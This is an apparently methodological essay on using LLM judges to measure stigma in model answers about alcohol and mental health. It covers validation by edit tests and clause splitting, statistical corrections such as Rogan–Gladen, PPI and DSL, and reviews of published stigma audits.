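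The auditor would write about 100 edits of each kind to real answers from both models. Half of the property-changing edits should remove blame from answers that contain it, because a judge may be better at detecting added blame than at recognising its absence. Coders who do not know which version is the original then label every version, and she drops the edits whose labels do not match what she intended. If the judge changes its verdict on 60 of 100 property-changing edits, *R* is 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.69.

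She should calculate both measures separately for each model's answers and count the edits where the judge labelled both versions correctly. If the judge labels the original as blaming and the edited version as harmless when the reverse is true, both labels are wrong, but the result still counts as a success in *R*.

### Splitting the property into clauses

The edit test shows that a judge missed a change, but not which part of the definition it failed to apply. Pita proposes grain calibration, which can identify that part. It splits a construct into yes-or-no questions, called clauses, that the judge answers separately, quoting the passage that supports each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label.

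In Pita's example, the moral concern for care, a detection clause tests whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability. A distinction clause tests whether someone's welfare is at stake, which separates care from general negativity. An appraisal clause tests whether the writer takes a stance on the suffering. Without this clause, a clinical report of an injury would count as care.

For blame, the auditor might use three clauses:

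1. Does the answer discuss a person's dependence, continued drinking or relapse?
2. Does it contain the idea that this is the person's fault?
3. Does it reject that idea?

The label is 1 if the judge answers yes to the first two clauses and no to the third. When the judge mislabels "That does not make him weak", the auditor can check whether it got the second or third clause wrong and can read the passage the judge quoted.

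Pita's original paper contains no new data. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tests the method on one construct, the moral concern with authority. The material was 748 Reddit texts with human labels, which a language model had adapted from English into European Portuguese. The first clause, *D*, asks whether the text refers to an authority or the social order. The other three ask whether it takes a stance on obedience (*A*₁), judges someone's conduct or fitness to hold power (*A*₂), or takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values (*A*₃). A text counts as being about authority if

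(*D* and (*A*₁ or *A*₂)) or *A*₃

Naming a president or the police is therefore not enough. Each model coded the texts twice, once with a single prompt containing the whole codebook and once through the clauses and the rule. The recovery gap is the F1 of the single prompt minus the F1 of the clauses, both measured against the human labels. Pita decided in advance to treat a gap below 0.05 as closed and one of 0.10 or more as open.

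| Model and language of the texts | F1, single prompt | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Portuguese | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Portuguese | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| AMALIA-9B, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |

With the single prompt, AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model, agreed with the human coders almost as well as the much larger models did, but the clauses reproduced only about half of that performance. Pita concludes that the rest probably came from shortcuts. In support, a panel of Claude Fable 5 readers examined 46 texts that AMALIA had coded as authority but all the human coders had rejected, and attributed 36 of these errors to surface cues, such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of an authority figure.

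Much of the gap may also arise because AMALIA cannot reliably tell whether a text mentions an authority. It answered yes to *D* for only 18% of the texts in the main test, although human coders had found the authority concern in about half the corpus. A model with this weakness will do badly on the clauses however it handles the single prompt. The panel's readings are also uncertain, since its two readers agreed on only 63% of the texts before a third pass settled the differences.

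A small gap is also hard to interpret. Pita acknowledges that it shows only that a model can reach the codes through the clauses, not that it does so when given the single prompt. Pita had also revised the prompts over seven rounds against human labels for the English corpus, so whether the gaps stay closed needs testing on new texts. An auditor can avoid the question of how the model handles the single prompt by using the clause-based labels, if they agree well enough with her coders.

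The method requires a definition that exists before coding starts, and it cannot show that the definition is right.

### Comparing several properties and methods

An audit that measures more than one property can also check whether the judge keeps them apart. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the standard tool in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows how measures of several properties by several methods correlate. Suppose that human coders and a judge both score the same answers for blame and for pity, with these results:

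| | Coders: blame | Coders: pity | Judge: blame | Judge: pity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: blame | (0.85) | | | |
| Coders: pity | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Judge: blame | **0.60** | 0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: pity | 0.28 | **0.55** | 0.70 | (0.94) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which come from repeating each measurement with a second team of coders or a second wording of the judge's instruction. The figures in bold are the convergent evidence, which compares the two methods on the same property. An auditor who checked only the bold figures might be satisfied.

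*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading such a matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix, as they are here. Each bold figure should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by different methods, and this judge meets that criterion because 0.60 and 0.55 are well above 0.30 and 0.28.

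The bold figures should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method, but the judge fails this test. Its blame and pity scores correlate at 0.70, while the coders' correlate at only 0.25. The judge is probably scoring a general impression of disrespect in both cases. The auditor could still use its scores to find disrespectful answers, but not to claim that one model blames people while the other pities them.

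Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the same logic to language models role-playing as particular people. They measured six personality traits with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and free-text answers that an LLM judge scored. Scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more than scores for different traits in 68%, 75% and 63% of the comparisons on three datasets, so the traits were only partly distinct.

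The same model answered all three kinds of question, so its response style may have raised some of the correlations. Zhang and colleagues accept that their check cannot rule this out. A second LLM judge is therefore a poor second method for an auditor, because both judges may rely on the same shortcut. Human coders or ratings by the people the answers describe are better choices.

### A judge that counted reports as errors

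In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) documents a judge that made more mistakes in one of the two conditions being compared. The paper also withdraws a conclusion from an earlier version.

The study used teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the agents' outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged every incompatible statement as a hallucination. In a later set of runs, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with them. Rodrigues had interpreted increases like this as false information spreading from agent to agent.

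But an agent that writes "the booking record says Lisbon, but we are going to Barcelona" has found an error, not made one. The judge's instructions told it to flag such a sentence anyway. Rodrigues had three newer judges go through 1,832 saved outputs and separate the wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to another source. The change in flagged errors is the sum of the two:

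change in flagged values = change in asserted values + change in attributed values

Between the two conditions, the apparent error rate changed by +20.0 percentage points, the rate of asserted errors by −2.1, and the rate of errors attributed to someone else by +22.0. The last two changes sum to the first, apart from rounding. The 95% interval for asserted errors ran from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so almost all of the apparent harm came from agents reporting a teammate's mistake. In the message condition, 49 of the 50 outputs by the other two agents attributed the wrong city to someone else, and none asserted it.

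That analysis had only ten trials with messages, and no human has yet checked the new judges' labels. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition and two Claude judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points when counting only errors that both judges found, and rose by 1.6 points when counting errors that either judge found. A small spread of false information is therefore still possible. The original finding of a large spread is no longer supported, and the runs behind the first version cannot be rescored because only the judge's summaries were saved, not the outputs.

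An audit of stigma can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two models each blame the drinker in 5% of their answers. The first mentions and rejects the idea of blame in another 4%, and the second in another 20%. A judge that flags every mention will report rates of 9% and 25%, so the model that argues against blame more often will look almost three times as bad. Edits that add a rejected belief to a harmless answer, like the one about weakness, would reveal this fault before the auditor compared the models.

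## Estimating rates and differences from judge labels

Even a judge that responds to the right property will mislabel some responses, and its false positives and false negatives rarely cancel out. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 responses from one model and flags 30% of them as stigmatising. It correctly flags 90% of stigmatising responses (a sensitivity of 0.90) but also flags 20% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.80). The true rate is 14.3%, because the judge flags about 1,290 of the 1,430 stigmatising responses and about 1,710 of the 8,570 harmless ones.

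### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If *θ* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the judge will on average flag a share

*p* = *θSe* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*)

of the responses. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

which in the example is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

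The raw rate is correct only when the number of false flags equals the number of missed cases, which for this judge occurs at a true rate of 67%. Below 67%, the raw rate is too high, so an audit of a rare property will usually overstate how common it is.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless and stigmatising responses equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator, and the auditor has to estimate *Se* and *Sp* from a calibration set that people have also coded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

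[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m₀* + *θ*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m₁*]/*J*²

where *n* is the number of responses with judge labels only, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of harmless and stigmatising responses in the calibration set. Suppose the auditor draws a separate random calibration set of 400, of which about 57 will be stigmatising. The standard error is then 2.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 87% of the variance and the 10,000 judged responses for only 5%, so running the judge on another 10,000 would barely help.

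The correction is unreliable for very rare properties. If the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.95, the judge flags 5.85% of responses. An auditor who estimates the specificity as 0.96 will get a corrected rate of 2.2%, and one who estimates it as 0.94 will get −0.2%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a group of reports where such mentions are common. If the judge flags nothing, as happened with one set of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), no correction can show whether the true rate is zero or the judge is missing every case.

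### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it for rates as

*θ*(PPI) = *p* − (*p*(cal) − *h*(cal))

where *p*(cal) is the share of the calibration set that the judge flags and *h*(cal) is the share that the coders mark. If the judge flags 124 of the 400 calibration responses (31%) and the coders mark 60 (15%), the judge is 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points from its 30% on the other 10,000 gives 14%.

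The tuned form, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the judge's two rates:

*θ*(PPI++) = *h*(cal) + *λ*(*p* − *p*(cal))

The judge flagged slightly more of the calibration set than of the other responses, which suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly more stigma than usual. PPI++ lowers the human rate to allow for this. With *λ* = 1 the formula is plain PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest at

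*λ** = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*/(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *m* is the size of the calibration set. In the example this is 0.39. The table gives each method's estimate from these counts, and its standard error if the judge's true error rates are those given above.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 30.0% | 0.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 13.6% | 2.8 |
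| Plain PPI | 14.0% | 2.1 |
| The 400 human labels alone | 15.0% | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 14.6% | 1.5 |

The raw rate has the smallest standard error but is by far the worst estimate. Plain PPI does worse than using the human labels alone because it gives the judge's flags too much weight. A response that this judge flags has a 43% chance of being stigmatising, and an unflagged one has a 2% chance, so a flag raises the probability by 41 points. Plain PPI weights each flag as if it raised the probability by 100 points, and it does better than the human labels alone only if the actual increase is more than about 50 points.

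Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The raw judge rates were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

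Those PPI++ intervals are still no narrower than the human votes alone could provide. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, which give a standard 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels could add little information.

### How many human labels to collect

The formulas from Chen and colleagues imply a simple rule for what a judge is worth. With PPI++, *m* human labels are as informative as

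*m*/(1 − *r*²*n*/(*n* + *m*))

human labels without a judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the coders'. In the example *r* is 0.53, so the 400 labels are worth about 550. The judge has contributed the equivalent of 150 more human labels, and even with unlimited judged responses it could not contribute more than 160.

| Human labels | 95% margin, humans alone | 95% margin, PPI++ | Equivalent human labels |
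|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.9 points | ±5.8 points | 139 |
| 400 | ±3.4 points | ±2.9 points | 551 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.9 points | 1,351 |

A more accurate judge is more useful, but the Rogan–Gladen correction works well only with a very accurate one. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. For this to hold when sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. For a property found in 5% of responses, both would have to be about 0.96. None of the seven judges they tested against human votes comparing chatbots met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

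The best weight *λ* also varies by task. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) compared people's answers to 68 survey questions with a language model's predictions and found that the best *λ* ranged from 0 to 0.72. An auditor should therefore estimate *λ* separately for each property she measures, such as blame or pity.

All these standard errors assume independent responses. If several responses share a prompt, the analyst should bootstrap whole prompts, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers when it compared reviews of them.

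### When the judge's errors differ between models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, it ranks them correctly, but the gap between their raw rates is only *J* times the true gap. With the judge above, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.

Unequal errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models both stigmatise in 10% of responses, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 on the first model and 0.80 on the second, perhaps because the second often mentions stigma in order to reject it. The raw rates are

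first model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

second model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%

The second model appears twice as bad. With 5,000 responses from each model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 15 percentage points, so the false result would look very certain.

Correcting both rates with a pooled calibration set widens the false gap. If the auditor averages the two specificities to 0.875, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1.3% for the first model and 18.7% for the second. The gap grows from 13.5 points to 17.4 because the formula divides it by *J*.

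*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
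| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but shared calibration estimated it to be 33 points less accurate. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers). PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

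Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't rule out a problem. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a false gap. Even two models with the same *J* can differ in sensitivity and specificity. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for one model, and the reverse for the other, a true rate of 10% in both would give raw rates of 27% and 17%. The auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

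Each audited model needs its own random sample of calibration responses, so comparing models takes many human labels. Any other groups being compared, such as answers to patients and answers to relatives, also need their own samples. With 400 human labels per model and true rates near 14%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two PPI++ estimates is about 4 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 1,600 labels per model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that different judges make different errors, so an uncorrected comparison also depends on which judge the researcher chose.

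### Design-based supervised learning

The auditor can learn more from 400 human labels by choosing how many flagged and unflagged responses to code. Few unflagged responses are stigmatising, so coding one usually reveals little. Suppose she codes 200 of the 3,000 flagged responses and 200 of the 7,000 unflagged ones. About 22% of the coded responses will be stigmatising, but she cannot use that figure as the rate for all 10,000, because flagged responses make up half of her sample and only 30% of the total.

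Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the uneven selection. It gives every response *i* a corrected label

*ỹᵢ* = *gᵢ* + (*rᵢ*/*πᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*)

Here *gᵢ* is a prediction of the human label from the judge's label and other known features, *yᵢ* is the human label, *rᵢ* is 1 if a person coded the response and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the response's chance of being selected for human coding. The method fits the model for *g* on one part of the data and applies it to another, so that a response's own human label is never used to fit the model that predicts it.

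In the example, *g* is 0.43 for a flagged response and the chance of selection is 1/15. A flagged response keeps the value 0.43 if it is not coded, gets about 9 if the coders mark it as stigmatising, and gets about −6 if they mark it as harmless. These values are not meaningful for a single response, but they average to the human rate even if the prediction model is poor. The standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for PPI++ with random selection.

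As with weighted prompts, *πᵢ* must be known and above zero for every item. Using the same 400 labels in the Rogan–Gladen estimator without weights would make the specificity appear to be 0.63 instead of 0.80, and the corrected rate would be negative.

Corrected labels can also be used in a regression, for example to estimate how stigma varies with the model, topic and response length. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this, including the R package dsl.

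*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) shows why even a good judge may need the correction. The best models, including GPT-5, matched the human labels about as well as the annotators matched one another. But the models' raw labels overstated how often speakers based solidarity with migrants on group membership, whereas compassion was the most common basis in the human labels. Correcting with DSL brought the results closer to the human pattern.

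*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud et al., 2025) compared DSL with PPI on four text collections, using labels from four models. It measured how far each method's regression coefficients fell from those based on expert labels for every text. On average, both methods did better than a small expert sample alone, and DSL did better than PPI. On a collection of misinformation, however, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert sample at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

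### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge returns the same label whether it gives "yes" a probability of 55% or 98%. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether keeping the probability improves the estimates. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability for each category in three collections covering opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest. Wang and Li then ran the same regressions with the probabilities and with only the most likely category.

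After human correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine combinations of model and collection. Errors fell by 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction like PPI and by 0.6% to 4.1% with one like DSL. DSL gains less because it already learns how much weight to give a label. Without human correction, the probabilities helped in only five of the nine combinations. Collecting them takes few resources, so an auditor who plans to correct her estimates has good reason to ask for them.

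In the same experiment, the uncorrected probabilities gave smaller errors than the DSL correction for all three models on the protest data and for two of the three on hate speech. The judges' bias in these cases was evidently smaller than the random error from using only 300 to 450 human labels. But a researcher cannot know this without human labels, and an uncorrected interval does not account for bias.

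### How often judge errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' labelling errors change a study's result. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, using several prompts per model, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

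The team counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. GPT-4o's labels showed a false difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it for 32% of hypotheses and reversed it for 4%. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which gives the two groups of hypotheses equal weight, was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. Across tasks, the risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing.

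High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human coders did not predict this risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a correct conclusion. A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

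These figures don't measure how often today's judges lead to wrong conclusions, because the newest models in the study date from 2025 and stronger ones probably make fewer errors. The human-labelled test is also an imperfect standard. Changing a few labels can make a result with *p* = 0.04 "wrong", and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. But many occurred far from it, so borderline cases explain only some of the errors.

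Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 combinations of remedies:

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace some model labels with human ones, without correction | Misses fewer real differences | 30–38% false positives |
| Use 100 random human labels alone | About 10% false positives | Misses many real differences |
| Use 1,000 random human labels alone | Overall risk of about 20%, the lowest of any remedy | Ten times the coding |
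| Correct with DSL or confidence-driven inference | False positives fall, to about 5% with the second method and 100 labels | Up to 60 points more missed or reversed differences than with uncorrected mixing |
| Choose the model that best matches the human labels | Overall risk about 4 points lower than always using GPT-4o | Small gain |

Confidence-driven inference tunes how much weight the model's labels get, as PPI++ does. In this method, people also label the texts that the model seems most likely to have mislabelled.

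The success of human labels alone appears to conflict with the finding by Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues that corrected estimates usually beat them, but the two teams measured different things. The first team tested whether a result crossed the significance threshold, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from its target. An auditor who reports rates with intervals is closer to the second case. She should still always calculate the estimate from her human labels alone, because this requires no extra labeling and shows how much the judge has added.

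Even after validation, researchers can selectively report the results from the prompts they prefer. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting results from all of them.

### What correction cannot repair

Every method here depends on how the auditor chose the calibration set. Suppose she picks 200 stigmatising and 200 harmless responses but treats them as a random sample. The judge flags 55% of them and the coders mark 50%, so plain PPI subtracts the 5-point difference from the raw 30% and gives 25%. PPI++ with *λ* = 0.39 gives 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 14.3%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common stigma is. Lee and colleagues regard this as its main advantage over PPI.

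That advantage disappears if the calibration responses are also easier than the rest. If she picked only clear cases, on which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95, Rogan–Gladen would give 27%. Labels borrowed from another study carry the same risk. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the estimates for two experimental conditions using 288 separately checked outputs, and the interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. More calibration data would narrow that interval but would not show that the error rates apply to the outputs under study.

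Correction also moves the judge's rate towards the coders' rate, whether or not the coders are right. If 15% of responses stigmatise and the coders overlook a third of them, every corrected estimate will approach 10%. Collecting more labels from the same coders would narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The standard methods assume that the coders' labels are correct, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where they are not.

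A flawed codebook can bias the corrected rate in a similar way, even when coders follow it exactly. If the auditor's definition of stigma includes pity but her coding rules leave it out, the coders will mark pitying answers as not stigmatizing. A judge that flags those answers will then appear to have low specificity, and the correction will remove them from the estimated rate.

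## Auditing stigma

Link and Phelan's five elements of stigma, from labelling to discrimination, make up a social process, and a single answer from a language model cannot carry out all of it. An audit of text therefore counts passages that express some part of the process, usually one of these four:

| Form | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising term | Uses a name that health bodies advise against | "Many addicts relapse in the first year." |
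| Stereotype | Attributes a bad trait to people because of their condition | "People who drink like this will lie to you." |
| Social distance | Expresses or recommends avoidance | "I wouldn't want him living next door." |
| Condescension | Treats people as less capable than other adults | "Don't ask her what she wants. Decide for her." |

Studies that cite the same definition can still count different things. Baes and colleagues quote Link and Phelan's requirement that the elements occur together, but their coders marked a text as stigmatising if it had any one of five features: a negative trait, a negative emotional reaction, negative treatment, demeaning language, or a condition's name used as a metaphor. This looser rule makes sense for short texts, which rarely contain all the elements, but it means that what the reported rate refers to depends on the coders' rules rather than the definition.

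### Counting terms

The audit by Mass General Brigham physicians, led by Yichen Wang, is mainly about vocabulary. The hospital's list gives a reason and an alternative for each term. For example, "addict" becomes "person with substance use disorder" and "clean" becomes "testing negative".

Even with a list this specific, a coder has to judge matches in context. The list includes "habit" on the grounds that it trivialises a medical disorder, so the coder has to decide whether a neutral question about drinking habits counts. The two institutes whose guidelines the physicians used have "abuse" and "alcoholism" in their official names, so a search for those words would flag an answer that refers a patient to one of them. Lists also go out of date. The models that Sethi and colleagues tested on hospital notes detected stigmatising language that was missing from existing guidelines.

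When the prompts told models to avoid stigmatizing language, the share of responses containing it fell from 35.4% to 6.3%, a drop of 82%. The hospital describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds. The result shows that models can follow a rule about vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that they stereotype less, because a model that avoids "addict" can still write that people with alcohol use disorder will lie to you.

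*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the models in Wang's study used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the user had used them first. It also cites a study in which models sometimes introduced such terms on their own when discussing addiction, although they usually used respectful language about depression and anxiety. An auditor should report echoed and introduced terms separately because they need different remedies. A model that repeats a wife's word for her husband, for example, may be matching her language.

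De Vries and Schaub describe experiments in which AI-generated text that stigmatised people with opioid use disorder made readers more punitive and less supportive of treatment, while destigmatising text made them more compassionate. These findings support measuring stigma in model output, but they do not show that a single listed term in a helpful answer has the same effect.

### Asking models survey questions

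A second approach asks models questions that researchers have long asked people. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) adapts vignettes from the US National Stigma Studies. Each describes a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or, as a control, ordinary daily troubles. The researchers varied the person's gender, race and education to make 72 vignettes and asked each model 14 questions about each vignette, for a total of 1,008 per model. The stigma score came from multiple-choice questions about whether the model would befriend the person, live next door to them, socialise or work closely with them, or let them marry into the family, and whether the person was likely to be violent.

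The five models were GPT-4o and four Llama models, all from 2023 or 2024. Their system prompt summarised good therapeutic practice, including not stigmatising clients, to give them the best chance of doing well. GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for alcohol dependence. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, did so 75% and 79% of the time. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

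No model showed stigma towards the person with daily troubles. This is useful discriminant evidence because it rules out a general tendency to choose unfriendly options. It leaves open which details of the other vignettes produced the stigma. In the alcohol vignette, the person is often hung-over and makes plans and then cancels them, and someone might hesitate to work closely with any colleague who behaved like that. A second control, describing a person who is equally unreliable because of overwork, would help separate the effect of alcohol dependence from that of unreliability.

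A model's stated willingness to live next to someone with schizophrenia is also hard to interpret, because a model has no neighbours and cannot act on the preference as a person might. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not correlate with the models' other behaviour. An auditor can therefore use the survey to compare how models respond to different conditions, but not to estimate how many of her 10,000 answers would make a patient feel rejected.

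### Stigma in written reasoning

*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* extends Moore's test, which examined the option a model chose, to the text the model writes before choosing. Sreehari Sankar and colleagues added vignettes for bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. They asked eight models to reason in a scratchpad and give a short rationale with each answer. Two clinical psychologists defined categories of stigma, such as assumptions of dangerousness, incompetence or burden, and a severity scale from 1 (none) to 5 (overt). Claude Opus 4.5 then applied the categories to the full collection.

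All eight models showed more stigma in their reasoning than in their answers. One model responded that it would probably be willing to have a woman with depression marry into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse. Asking models to reason first made their final answers less stigmatising. Telling them to act as a therapist typically also made their answers less stigmatising, but it made most models' reasoning more stigmatising.

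Part of the gap between reasoning and answers comes from how the team counted stigma. An answer counts as stigmatising only if the model chooses one of the two options on the stigmatising side, while reasoning counts if any phrase in it reaches severity 2, or "low stigma". Reasoning therefore has more chances to be counted, and the threshold is lower. When the team counted only phrases of severity 3 or more, the gap persisted for most models but largely disappeared for the Llama models.

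The category the team calls pathologisation also includes some debatable cases. The eating disorder vignette describes someone who tracks every calorie, weighs himself most mornings and fears losing control if he eats one "cheat meal". A model wrote that he "shows signs of an eating disorder", and the clinicians rated this as moderate stigma because it ignored the wellness culture around him. But the team had written the vignette to represent an eating disorder, so the rating penalised the model for recognising the intended condition. The criticism is more convincing for the daily troubles vignette, where models often treated ordinary worry as a symptom. Pathologisation accounted for most of the tags for eating disorders and bipolar disorder, so the finding that those conditions attract some of the most stigma depends heavily on whether one accepts the category.

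Sankar and colleagues also argue that stigma should count even when the model overrides it, because models usually outweighed a stigmatising premise with another consideration instead of rejecting the premise. In the marriage example, the model does not reject the idea that untreatable people may be shunned, and that idea could determine the answer for someone whose condition is chronic. They saw no case in which a model called a stereotype unfounded and dropped it on clinical grounds.

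The argument works well for that example because the condition is in the text. It is less persuasive for the same model's remark that "the ethical stance opposes stigma", which the clinicians rated 4 out of 5 for presenting acceptance as a virtue. Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of a model's attitudes because, as the paper notes, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If an application hides the reasoning from users, an auditor who wants to know what users read should label only the final text.

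### What the clinicians' agreement covers

The two clinicians independently rated 100 pieces of reasoning for severity and discussed the larger differences. The team then removed examples with an average severity below 2 and some that appeared only when the model was acting as a therapist. For the remaining 49, weighted kappa was 0.748 and alpha was 0.775.

These figures are little help in judging whether the clinicians agreed on if a passage was stigmatising at all, the decision on which the reported rates depend. Most examples that both clinicians considered harmless had been removed, along with those that one rated 1 and the other 2. Agreement on all 100 might have been higher or lower, since removing one end of a scale also removes easy matches. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the coefficients use the ratings from before or after the discussion.

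The judge achieved a precision of 95.1%, a recall of 91.6% and an F1 of 93.3% on 100 examples, but the clinicians reviewed Claude's own tags rather than labelling the examples from scratch. Each tag came with a highlighted phrase, a proposed severity and an explanation, and the clinicians could see which model had written the reasoning. A severity score counted as correct if it was within one point of the clinician's, so a 3 from Claude and a 2 from a clinician would match even though only the 3 meets the stricter threshold. The figures therefore show that experts found Claude's tags acceptable, but they probably overstate how often experts working alone would have produced the same ones.

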